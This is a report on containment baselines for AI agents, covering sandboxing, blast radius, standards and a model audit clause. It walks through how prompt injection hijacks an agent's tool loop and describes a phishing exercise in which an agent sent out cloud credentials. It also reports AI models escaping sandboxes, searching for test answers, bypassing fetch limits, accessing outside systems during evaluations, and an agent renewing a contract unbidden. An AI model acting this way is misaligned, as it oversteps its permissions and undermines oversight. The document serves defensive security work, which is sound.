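# Containment baselines for AI agents in organisations: what they require, how they are adopted, and how deployments become harder to attack

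## What a containment baseline is and why agents need one

A containment baseline is a written minimum standard that every AI agent deployment in an organisation must meet. It specifies where the agent's code and tools run, and which files, networks and credentials they can reach. An agent here is software that uses a language model to decide how to pursue a goal and acts through tools.

Agents now have so much access that they need a containment baseline, which mainly limits how much damage a failure could do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its engineering account *How we contain Claude across products* that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic splits the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. It reports that better models and safeguards have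 made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows with each new permission.

### A coding agent at work

Suppose the parser in a company's private repository has a bug, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent may read the code, run tests that the company has approved, and submit its fix as a draft pull request, a proposed change that a person still has to accept. It may not bypass security controls or put code into production. The example comes from *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs by OpenAI, another company that sells agents.

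Besides the model, an agent needs tools and a harness. A tool is anything the agent can call to act or to fetch data, such as a shell, a database connection, or a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to reach outside systems. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the machine on which commands run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts work together in a loop. The harness puts the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the developer's request into one list of messages and sends it to the model. If the text the model returns contains a tool call, such as a command to open the parser's source file, the harness executes the call, adds the result to the list and sends the whole list back. The loop repeats until the model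 signals that it has finished.

The model only produces text, and the harness turns that text into action. As OpenAI warns, a harness provides no isolation by itself. If the harness runs under the developer's account on the developer's laptop, a command from the model can reach whatever the developer can, including keys and cloud passwords unrelated to the parser.

Prompt injection exploits this loop. In the parser example it goes like this:

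1. An attacker plants instructions somewhere the agent will read, for instance in a file in the repository. OpenAI's version tells the agent to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test.
2. The agent opens the file as an ordinary part of looking for the bug, and the harness adds the contents to the message list.
3. The model now works from a list that holds the developer's request, the company's rules and the attacker's text side by side. Nothing outside the model forces it to treat the attacker's lines as mere data.
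4. The model produces a tool call that serves the attacker, and the harness executes it with the agent's own permissions.

An attack on an agent may leave little evidence. Anthropic notes that when a poisoned tool result steers an agent into sending data out, the log records a successful, authorised call.

Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source OpenClaw-type assistants, which run on a user's own machine and support third-party extensions. All four mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context. An attack also doesn't need the user to do anything. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites EchoLeak, a mid-2025 flaw in Microsoft Copilot that let a crafted email trigger the assistant to send out sensitive data without anyone clicking on anything. The paper calls this kind of attack indirect because the instructions arrive in outside content, and reserves "direct"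 for instructions that go straight into the prompt.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic groups the risks of agents by where the harm starts. User misuse means a user maliciously or carelessly directs the agent to do something harmful, such as a developer telling it to skip a check he finds annoying. Model misbehaviour means the agent takes a harmful action nobody asked for. External attackers work through the agent's tools, files or network connections, using prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

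Model misbehaviour has already been observed, though it sounds the most speculative of these. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also reports cases on real websites, where Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its own fetch tool. The company judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal. It considers the events in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* much more serious, because Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

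Newer Claude models reach outside their sandbox less often, at least in tests. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could not be solved. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Two weeks later Anthropic published another evaluation, called Siren. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives its rates as 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. The rates differ between the two evaluations, but both fall with each newer version of Mythos. Neither set of figures predicts behaviour in daily use. Mythos 5.2 also said more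 often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, which makes its good score harder to interpret.

A single control in a containment baseline can prevent harm from several sources. For example, nobody can extract a credential from a sandbox it never enters, whether the attempt results from a user's carelessness, a model's unexpected workaround or a planted instruction.

### Why instructions and training cannot carry the load

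The easiest control to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never install unapproved packages". In Siren, stating the environment's rules reduced attempts to cross its boundary. But Pirch and colleagues point out that such guidance acts only through the model, so later text in the same context can override it. OpenAI says that "instructions alone are a weak defense", and Exame reports that Anthropic's documentation for managed agents tells customers not to count model behaviour as a security control. These statements are more credible because both companies would have a commercial reason to claim the opposite.

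The clearest case is a controlled exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, in which a researcher phished an employee into launching Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a malicious prompt. The email looked like an ordinary request to run something for a colleague. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of the team's 25 runs.

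Twenty-five runs of a single prompt do not give a general failure rate, and Anthropic does not name the model version. The exercise matters because the instruction came through the user. Anthropic's model-level defences judge actions against the user's intent, so they had nothing unusual to detect. The company says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It believes controls in the environment would have prevented this, with a network rule that blocks the outgoing request whatever its purpose and a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach.

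Training has achieved a good deal more against instructions hidden in outside content. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the attack as it goes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes later results from the system card (the safety report Anthropic publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 5. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers late-2026 results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests whose items the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*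 provides an older point of comparison.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no figure | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
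| Gemini 4 Argon | no figure | 2.3% within 15 | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | no figure | 94.3% within 15 | iAfrica |

The rows come from different tests and do not form a single ranking, but they do show that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 100 attempts, that would be about 9.5% for Opus 4.7 and about 99% for Opus 4.5. The measured values are lower, probably because a target that has withstood many variants of an attack tends to withstand the next one too. The measured rate for Opus 4.7 still rises about fiftyfold between the first attempt and the hundredth, and an attacker who can file bug reports can easily try a hundred times.

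An attack success rate also applies only to the setting in which it was measured. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a constrained coding test. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt with safeguards. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported rates of 7.03% for single attempts in a coding environment and 2.09% with safeguards, both well above the 0.5% in the table.

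The best evidence against the need for a containment baseline is a recent result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that browser attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. This is remarkable because OpenAI had conceded that the problem might never go away entirely. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and even if the scenarios were a fair random sample, zero successes in 129 trials would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The result also has no bearing on cases where a phished employee types the attacker's instructions himself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, shows more plainly that progress against outside attackers did not extend to misuse. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but in agent settings without production safeguards,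 it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

An organisation that chooses a better model may therefore still not know how often that model will fail on the organisation's own repositories, next year, against a persistent attacker, so it needs limits that hold when the model fails.

### The terms, and what a baseline is not

*Containment* means limits on what an agent can do, enforced outside the model. The definition excludes system prompts, safety training and classifiers that judge the agent's behaviour. It also excludes human approval of each step, which becomes less effective as requests accumulate. A *sandbox* is an execution environment that exposes only specified files, processes and network destinations to the code inside it; several isolation technologies can provide one. The *containment baseline* is the minimum set of containment controls that every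 covered deployment must have. A team may add to it, but needs an exception, which is a recorded permission with an end date, to run with less.

*Blast radius* is the harm an agent can still do after all enforced controls are counted. OpenAI calls this the "effective" blast radius and separates it from the reachable surface, which is everything the agent can access, change or contact. Anthropic uses "blast radius" more loosely for the damage that is possible in theory. This report uses the stricter sense because it reflects changes in the controls. For the parser agent on an open laptop, the blast radius includes the developer's cloud account. In a sandbox that holds one copy of the repository and no credentials, it shrinks to that copy and whatever the agent proposes in its pull request.

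The *attack bar* is the least skill, effort and access an attacker needs to turn a deployment to serious harm despite its controls. It is a working term that no standards body backs, and it has no unit, but it can still be used to compare deployments. On the open laptop, an attacker who wants the cloud credentials needs one persuasive piece of text placed where the agent or a helpful employee will pick it up. With the sandbox in place, the same text may still hijack the agent, but the credentials are not in the sandbox, so the attacker must also break out of it or abuse something it permits. A smaller blast radius can therefore raise the attack bar without making the model harder to fool. How high the bar should be depends on which attackers an organisation expects.

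Threat lists and risk frameworks resemble baselines but do different jobs. A threat list names what can go wrong. OpenAI's guide lists eight classes of failure, from prompt injection to tampering with audit records, and Chhabra and colleagues sort threats into five categories. Such a list helps an author decide what the baseline must cover, but a deployment cannot pass or fail it. A risk framework helps an organisation decide which risks to address and who is responsible for them. One example is the Generative AI Profile from NIST, the US standards institute. Chhabra and colleagues observed in 2025 that it had not yet been fully adapted to autonomous agents.

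A product setting is the closest thing to a baseline and the easiest to mistake for one. Claude Code, for example, offers a sandbox that denies network access by default and confines writing to the workspace. As Anthropic describes it, the sandbox allows reading, and a process outside it determines for each command whether to enforce it. The network rule would have stopped the theft in the February phish, but the reading rule would not have. An organisation may well use such a setting to meet its baseline. The baseline itself should state the required result, for example that no process the agent starts can read the developer's cloud credentials, so that someone can check it on any product.

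### What containment leaves open

A contained agent can still make mistakes. The parser fix may introduce a new bug, or the agent may spend an afternoon on the wrong file, and a sandbox prevents neither. The agent can also damage anything inside its boundary. Anthropic says that if Claude were compromised while running as its desktop agent, it could still damage the folder the user has shared with it. Code review, tests and backups have to handle these problems.

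Harmful actions that the agent has permission to take are harder to prevent. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, every technical control allows the payment, and the company has a contract that nobody with authority approved. Limits on file and network access cannot block this payment without also blocking legitimate ones. OpenAI proposes tying the agent's authority to its assigned task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment.

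## Where a requirement to sandbox agents can come from

A law, a contract, an auditor, an insurer or an internal policy can require an organisation to sandbox its agents. The texts with the most legal force require security in proportion to risk and let the organisation choose the technique. Explicit instructions to isolate agents come mainly from voluntary documents, often written by companies that sell isolation products. An organisation that wants a firm sandboxing rule will therefore usually have to write its own and use the outside texts to justify it.

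### Law and regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that took effect in 2018, applies to agents that handle personal data as it does to other software. Its Article 32 requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", chosen with regard to the risk, the state of the art and the cost, but does not list isolation among its examples. A company that let a support agent read every customer record, with no limit enforced outside the model, might find this hard to defend after a breach. It could still argue that some other measure was appropriate.

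The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Once those rules apply, Article 15 requires such systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Prompt injection is such an attempt, but a sandbox only limits what a hijacked agent can reach, so Article 15 is a better argument for injection defences than for containment. An ordinary coding agent is also unlikely to count as high-risk. The "regulatory sandboxes" mentioned in the Act are supervised schemes for trying out new AI systems and are unrelated to isolating code.

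US federal agencies must select security controls from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue that includes a control on isolation. That control, SC-39, reads "Maintain a separate execution domain for each executing system process." Any modern operating system meets this by giving each process its own memory. The parser agent on the developer's open laptop would pass, even though it can read his cloud credentials. A containment baseline that cites SC-39 therefore also needs to specify which files and credentials the agent must not be able to access.

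On their wording alone, none of these three texts makes a missing sandbox a breach.

### Contracts and procurement

A contract can be as specific as the customer likes. For example, a bank that buys a service built on agents can require the supplier to run all agent code in a sandbox that holds no customer credentials, and can claim damages or end the contract if the supplier does not.

It is difficult to word a contract so that both sides understand it in the same way. In *The Agent Baseline*, a post for the security company Snyk, Huszcza (2026) writes that "agent governance" can mean at least five different things depending on who is selling it. He describes two products that vendors could honestly sell under that name. One inspects and blocks an agent's outgoing network calls, and the other issues short-lived credentials. A customer who owns both may believe nothing more is needed, even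 though nobody has tested how the agent behaves under attack. A contract is safer if it states a result, for example that agent code cannot contact any destination outside an agreed list.

Government purchasing may add some pressure to sandbox agents in 2027. On 26 October 2026 CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, published a four-year strategy called *CISA 2030*. According to GitLab's *CISAの新サイバー戦略が、ソフトウェア開発に求めるもの* (2026), the agency has given itself 180 days, until late April 2027, to publish an implementation plan. GitLab expects the plan to become the benchmark for federal agencies and their suppliers.

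GitLab sells a software development platform to governments, so it gains if suppliers take the strategy seriously. The isolated, disposable environments it describes in the same article are features of its own product. The strategy states that it is mainly about industrial control technology, with the safe adoption of AI as one goal among several. Until the plan appears, a supplier should not cite *CISA 2030* as a sandboxing mandate.

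### Certification, audit and insurance

Security certificates tend to enforce rules that an organisation has already chosen. ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used international standard for managing information security, requires an organisation to assess its risks, select controls and list them in a "statement of applicability". Auditors then check whether the organisation has put those controls in place. If the list includes sandboxing for agents, an auditor can record a failure when a team skips it. A company that leaves sandboxing off the list can hold a valid certificate while its agents run on laptops without a sandbox. A customer who cares about containment should therefore ask a supplier for the statement as well as the certificate.

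Insurers can hold a company to the answers it gives on an application form. In 2022 the US insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, a manufacturer. The manufacturer had attested that it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers alleged that only the firewall had this protection. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

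A question about agents could lead to the same dispute. A company that answers "all our coding agents run in a sandbox" has to know that this is true of every run, and the person filling in the form can easily be wrong. On GitLab's agent platform, for example, an automated task whose sandbox cannot start runs without one by default. GitLab says the job log then shows a warning and the network rules no longer apply. If the task finishes normally, nobody has a reason to open the log.

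### Voluntary standards and vendor guidance

Voluntary documents come much closer to describing a sandbox, though NIST's newest one is about identity. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) covers ten design tenets that three NIST staff members and a colleague from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published on 27 October 2026. Under these tenets, every agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and its permissions are kept separate from whatever it decides to try. NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

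NIST's ten tenets strongly support the credential rules in a containment baseline, but as reported they do not cover where an agent's code should run. They are design advice published on a blog, and a practice guide is to follow. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, so an organisation that made all ten mandatory today would probably be unable to comply fully. Searches for these documents may need the term "super intelligence", or SI, which NIST now uses instead of AI because of an executive order of September 2026.

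The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also sells software for running AI, is much more direct about sandboxes. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* presents three controls as "mandatory":

- blocking network access to arbitrary sites
- blocking file writes outside the workspace
- blocking writes to configuration files anywhere

NVIDIA's security testers use "mandatory" here to show how important they consider these controls. They also tell readers to adapt everything to their use case and risk tolerance, and nobody is required to follow the guidance.

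NVIDIA's guidance makes three controls mandatory but only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the three mandatory controls alone would have left the employee's cloud credentials readable. A containment baseline that borrows from this guidance should make blocking these reads mandatory too.

NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model*, part of a reference design for managed workspaces, states its baseline controls as commands. One is "Run agent tools inside the managed workspace." Another requires everyone to log in only through a company access broker. An organisation can adopt such commands almost unchanged if it has defined "managed workspace" precisely enough for someone to check compliance.

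### The Agent Baseline

The most detailed voluntary text is the Agent Baseline, which three companies drafted together. Docker makes tools for running software in containers, Snyk tests software for security flaws, and Keycard manages identity and access for agents. Docker's *A new security baseline for enterprise agentic adoption* (2026) dates the version 1.0 draft to 30 July 2026. The companies launched it at the Black Hat security conference and took public comments until 30 September. They asked commenters to point out missing controls, give evidence that a control does not work, and describe cases where a requirement takes too much effort.

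*Six security outcomes for safely building, deploying and operating AI agents*, a draft white paper by Familusi, Manning and colleagues, groups 35 controls under six outcomes.

| Outcome | Controls | What an organisation must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | 7 | Keep a record of its agents, their owners, components and access |
| Constrain | 4 | Limit which components an agent may use, where its code runs and what it can reach |
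| Authorize | 9 | Tie each action to an identity, a task and authority that expires |
| Observe | 6 | Reconstruct what an agent did and on whose behalf |
| Validate | 4 | Test agents and check what they produce |
| Respond | 5 | Stop an agent, revoke its access and keep essential work going |

The white paper also labels each of its 35 controls by type. Only eight are labelled "Enforcement", four under Constrain and four under Authorize. The others produce records, decisions, evidence, tests or responses to incidents. They may well be useful, but they don't contain agents, so someone writing a containment baseline needs only a small part of the document.

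CON-03 is the most important control for sandboxing. It begins "Runs agent-controlled code and tools inside a risk-appropriate boundary" and then separates that boundary from the host, other projects, credentials and workloads. This wording describes a capability and contains neither "must" nor "should". Of the 35 controls, only CON-04, which covers capability profiles, uses "shall". The main text of the white paper is more direct, with instructions such as "Run each agent task in a sandbox".

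"Risk-appropriate" is also vague. A team could claim that an ordinary container is appropriate to its risk, an auditor could disagree, and nothing in CON-03 would settle the argument. An organisation that adopts the control has to specify which boundary is strong enough for which agents.

#### Status after the comment period

Agent Baseline next published a companion document, *The Secure Software Factory* (version 1, 13 October 2026), which applies the six outcomes to systems in which agents turn a ticket or specification into tested code. The document, also open for comment, sets four boundaries around an agent: the sandbox, the network, the supply chain, and identity and access. These boundaries stay the same whether a developer, a fixed workflow or another agent chooses the next step. On this view, a developer who watches an agent closely still needs to run it in a sandbox.

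*From baseline to Secure Software Factory* (Aleyner, 2026), written for Docker on 21 October, three weeks after comments on the Baseline closed, announces the companion document. It refers to the Baseline as the July publication and doesn't mention a final version. Anyone citing the Baseline should therefore give the draft's date and check the project's public changelog for a successor. Huszcza writes that the controls have permanent identifiers, so that a reference to CON-03 in a policy or an audit finding will still identify the control in future. The control's wording could still change, which is another reason to include the date.

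#### Whether the authors' products shaped it

All three companies sell products that help meet the Baseline. In its announcement, Docker names Docker Sandboxes, which runs agents in microVMs (small virtual machines with their own kernels), and Docker AI Governance, which centrally manages what agents can access. These correspond closely to CON-03 and CON-04. Keycard's business is identity and authorisation, the subject of the largest group of controls. Snyk works on testing and on keeping agents within their authority. A reader may fairly suspect that the companies based the minimum requirements for agent security on the products they already sell.

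The authors have replied to this. Aleyner calls the Baseline "open, vendor-neutral", and Huszcza promises that it will stay open source. Potrec goes further in *Agent Baseline*, a post for Keycard, saying that none of the three companies currently covers all six outcomes and that the authors did not write a framework and then declare themselves compliant with it.

Potrec's reply answers the charge of self-certification but doesn't show that the choice of controls was neutral. A vendor that covers only two outcomes still profits from a standard that requires them, and its co-authors have a chance to sell what it doesn't cover. Huszcza more or less describes this when he says that mapping a company's tools against the outcomes makes it easier to discuss what to buy and build.

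The wording of the controls is a better defence. CON-03 names no product or isolation technology, and Familusi and colleagues write that the Baseline requires no new agent platform. An organisation could try to meet CON-03 with GitLab's sandbox, for instance, which is built on Anthropic software. CON-04 looks more like a description of a product, but a small company could probably meet it with version-controlled configuration files and a named person who approves changes.

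The lack of evidence that the controls work seems a more serious weakness than the authors' interests. Familusi and colleagues support the controls with reasoning and a worked example but report no measurements. According to Agentpedia (2026), an online guide that carries little weight on its own, the project discloses its commercial interests and unfinished evidence work, and rejects the claim "Agent Baseline compliant". The draft therefore seems useful as a source of wording, but it offers little assurance that the controls work.

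### How voluntary text becomes binding

A private standard can become a legal requirement, as happened with the security rules for payment cards. In December 2004 Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their separate security programmes into one standard, PCI DSS, for companies that handle card data. At first, merchants had to comply only because their contracts with the banks that processed their card payments required it. The card companies could fine those banks, which could pass the fines on to merchants. In 2009 Nevada passed a law, effective January 2010, that required businesses accepting payment cards to comply with the current version of the standard.

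The card companies succeeded because a merchant could not take card payments without them. Docker, Snyk and Keycard have no such power, since nobody needs their permission to run an agent. Someone else would have to impose the Agent Baseline, such as a large bank that writes CON-03 into its supplier contracts or an insurer that puts it on an application form. This is conceivable, because large finance and insurance companies can impose terms on their suppliers, and Aleyner says that conversations with security leaders at such companies shaped the *Secure Software Factory*, although discussing a document does not commit them to enforcing it.

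Nevada's reference to the "current version" suits a mature standard with an orderly revision process. The Agent Baseline is a draft, so the same phrase would let three vendors change a supplier's contractual duties by editing a file. A contract that cites the baseline should specify the version and reproduce the text of the controls it relies on.

### An internal policy clause that an auditor can check

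Internal policy has the least force outside the organisation, but it can be the most exact source of obligation and is the quickest to change. GitLab published the *GitLab Security Standard* in October 2026 and says it applies the standard to its own software development. The standard has five stages, one of which is "Isolate", and agents gain more freedom in steps, much as a new engineer would. GitLab sells an agent platform, so it has an obvious reason to advertise such a standard, but its example still shows that an organisation can adopt an isolation rule without waiting for a regulator.

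Many policies would fail at the wording. "Agents should run in suitably isolated environments" sounds sensible, but no deployment could ever be shown to break it. A clause that an auditor can use might read:

> **Agent containment**
>
> 1. Every process that a covered agent starts must run in a sandbox. The platform team must build the sandbox from an approved template and an assigned capability profile.
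> 2. The profile must list the files, network destinations, credentials and computing resources available to the agent. The sandbox must block access to everything else. Neither the agent nor its user may change the profile.
> 3. If the sandbox cannot start, or the platform cannot verify the profile, the agent must not run.
> 4. For each run, the platform must record the agent, the person or service that started it, the profile version, and whether the sandbox started. It must store this record outside the sandbox for at least twelve months.
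> 5. A deployment that does not meet points 1 to 4 may run only under a written exception. The exception must name an accountable owner, the reason, the substitute controls and an expiry date no more than 90 days away.

The twelve months and the 90 days are placeholders that an organisation should replace with its own figures. A separate rule has to define which agents are covered.

Point 1 lets an auditor count failures: he can take the list of covered agents, pick some runs, and look for processes outside a sandbox. The wording includes everything the agent starts because a harness may isolate its shell commands while an MCP server it launched runs outside the sandbox on the same machine. The approved template closes a gap that GitLab describes in its own product. GitLab's check looks for a particular sandbox program inside the job, but a project that supplies its own container image also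 decides where that program comes from. GitLab says it cannot guarantee complete isolation in such cases.

Point 2 moves the limits from the prompt into the environment. Potrec shows why this matters with the security evaluations in which agents broke into real companies' systems. The agents had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. An auditor who read only the instructions would have approved the exercise. With a written profile, an auditor can compare the permitted destinations with the connections the sandbox actually allows.

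Point 3 covers the silent failure that could cause problems for an insurance applicant. Since version 19.6, GitLab has offered an administrator setting that stops any automated task whose sandbox cannot start, and individual projects cannot override it in their configuration files. An auditor can check the setting in a minute. Without point 3, a team that left the setting off would not have broken the policy.

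Point 4 gives the auditor evidence that the agent could not have written. If the record were kept inside the sandbox, a hijacked agent might be able to alter it. To check the parser fix, the auditor could start from the pull request, find the run that produced it, and look up the profile version in force at the time. A missing record also counts as a failure, because the clause requires recording.

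Teams will need exceptions, and a policy that doesn't allow them encourages teams to hide their deployments. Point 5 follows the Agent Baseline's control DIS-03, which includes an accountable owner and an expiry date in the record of every exception. The expiry date gives the auditor a definite violation to look for, because an agent still running without a sandbox on day 91 breaks the policy, however good the original reason was.

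The clause cannot make up for a badly chosen profile. Potrec concedes the same about the whole Agent Baseline, whose controls enforce whatever scope an organisation sets, even a vague one. If the parser agent's profile allows access to the production database, an auditor may find every point satisfied even though the agent should never have had that access. Someone who understands the work therefore has to approve each profile.

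An organisation can add a line saying that the clause implements CON-03 and CON-04 of the Agent Baseline draft of 30 July 2026. This helps customers and auditors who use the draft's terms, and the clause still works if the draft changes or disappears. The table compares the external texts and includes GitLab's standard as an example of an internal one.

| Document | Issuer and date | Status | Force of the wording | What it contains on isolation |
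|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | EU, applies since 2018 | Law | Mandatory | "Appropriate" measures; isolation not named |
| AI Act, Article 15 | EU, 2024 | Law, for high-risk systems | Mandatory once the duties apply | Resilience against outside manipulation; isolation not named |
| SP 800-53, control SC-39 | NIST, revision 5 of 2020 | Binding on US federal agencies | Command | "Separate execution domain" for each process; not specific to agents |
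| ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO and IEC, 2022 edition | Voluntary, certifiable | Mandatory for certificate holders | Depends on the controls the organisation selects |
| Design tenets for agent identity | NIST, October 2026, as reported by Biometric Update | Voluntary, practice guide to follow | Design advice | Minimal, revocable access; no rule reported on where code runs |
| Sandboxing guidance | NVIDIA | Voluntary | "Mandatory" and "recommended" | Limits on network access and file writes; limits on reads only recommended |
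| Managed-workspace controls | NVIDIA | Reference design | Command | "Run agent tools inside the managed workspace" |
| Agent Baseline, CON-03 and CON-04 | Familusi and colleagues, July 2026 | Voluntary draft | Description in CON-03, "shall" in CON-04 | "Risk-appropriate boundary" and central capability profiles |
| Secure Software Factory | Agent Baseline, October 2026 | Voluntary, version 1, open for comment | Reference architecture | Sandbox as one of four boundaries at every level of autonomy |
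| GitLab Security Standard | GitLab, October 2026 | Internal policy of one company | Set by GitLab for its own work | "Isolate" as one of five stages |

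## Deciding which agents the baseline covers and how strictly

The policy clause above applies to "covered" agents, so somebody has to decide which agents those are. Covering every agent equally sounds safest, but a tool that summarises public news would then take up as much of the reviewers' time as an agent that pays customers. A more practical procedure has four steps:

1. List the agents, including pilots.
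2. Map what each one can really reach.
3. Set a threshold above which the owner must register an agent.
4. Assign each registered agent a tier, which determines what it needs beyond the minimum controls.

### Listing the agents and mapping their reach

Agents are hard to count because many never appear as installed software. Familusi and colleagues give the example of a plain text file that is documentation in one directory and a working part of an agent in another. A user can also connect a new MCP server to an approved coding agent halfway through a task, and the software inventory will not change. Familusi and colleagues recommend extending the tools a company already uses to scan its code, laptops and cloud accounts, then comparing the findings with the register.

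In one model, business teams register and own their agents, while the security team writes the rules on what to register. OpenAI suggests recording, for each agent, an accountable owner, the business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take.

Little can be learned about what an agent can access from its stated purpose. To map the access of the parser agent from the first section, someone has to list every login available on the developer's laptop, such as the code host, the cloud account and a loaded SSH key, and check what each one permits. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

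The map also has to include other agents. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component used by a customer support agent and moves from there to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. An attacker may therefore be able to reach payments through a support agent that has no access to them itself.

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Familusi and colleagues point to the "lethal trifecta" of untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate externally. A prompt injection can make an agent with all three leak data, so the map should show them side by side.

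### The registration threshold

Familusi and colleagues want companies to observe all their agents but require registration only for those above a threshold. The company accepts the risk of leaving agents below the threshold unregistered, while an unregistered agent above it is a problem for the security team to fix.

Their incentive for registering is access. A registered agent gets approved connections and credentials from a broker, a service outside the sandbox that supplies short-lived access when needed. An unregistered agent "receives nothing", so it can do little of value. A developer who wants his agent to open pull requests registers it because that is the quickest way to connect it.

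This works only if the broker is the agents' sole means of access. On a laptop where the developer is already logged in everywhere, an unregistered agent can use the developer's SSH key, so the developer gains nothing by registering it. The company first has to keep long-lived credentials out of the environments where agents run, or make its important systems refuse them.

A workable threshold might require registration for any agent that can do at least one of these things:

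- run code on a machine that holds company data or credentials
- read confidential information
- change a shared record, spend money or contact anyone outside the company
- start work without a person asking

The list describes agents' abilities because their purposes can be a misleading guide to risk. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that was supposed to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. It could change other people's records, although few people would have called a gym-booking assistant risky.

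The six agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out many agents that companies already want, including two of the three examples below. An organisation that runs them anyway should record its reasons.

### Three measures applied to three deployments

OpenAI compares deployments by their reachable surface, their effective blast radius (the harm that enforced controls still allow) and their *maximum completed effect*. The last is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

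The deployments in the table are invented.

| | Coding agent on a laptop | Shared HR assistant | Unattended refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Runs under the developer's account with no sandbox | Answers 2,000 employees through one service account | Reads customer emails and pays refunds day and night |
| Reachable surface | Repository, home folder, SSH key, cloud login, any website | Every personnel record | Customer emails, order records, payment service |
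| Existing control | A colleague must approve each merge | Records are read-only, and answers go only to employees | No refund may exceed €200 |
| Effective blast radius | Anything the cloud login permits, plus theft of the keys | Disclosure of personnel records within the company | Wrong refunds and misuse of customer data |
| Maximum completed effect | Deletion of a production database | Disclosure of everyone's pay and sick leave | About €84,000 in wrong refunds overnight |

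The coding agent's existing control covers merging code into the main version but not the cloud login, which is the source of the worst outcome. The HR assistant cannot change records, but it could disclose them, and OpenAI notes that disclosure cannot always be undone.

The refund agent's maximum completed effect is the total it can pay before anyone checks, rather than the €200 limit on each payment, because nobody has to make another decision after the first refund. If the agent can pay 30 refunds an hour and the finance team checks them at 8 a.m., it can make 420 payments in the 14 hours from 6 p.m., or €84,000. A limit on the nightly total would reduce this far more than a lower limit per refund.

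### Assigning a tier

Three tiers are probably enough for most organisations:

- **Tier 1:** each run can use only data that the person who started it may already see, and someone else must approve any lasting change outside the sandbox.
- **Tier 2:** a run can use other people's data or authority, but cannot complete a costly or irreversible change.
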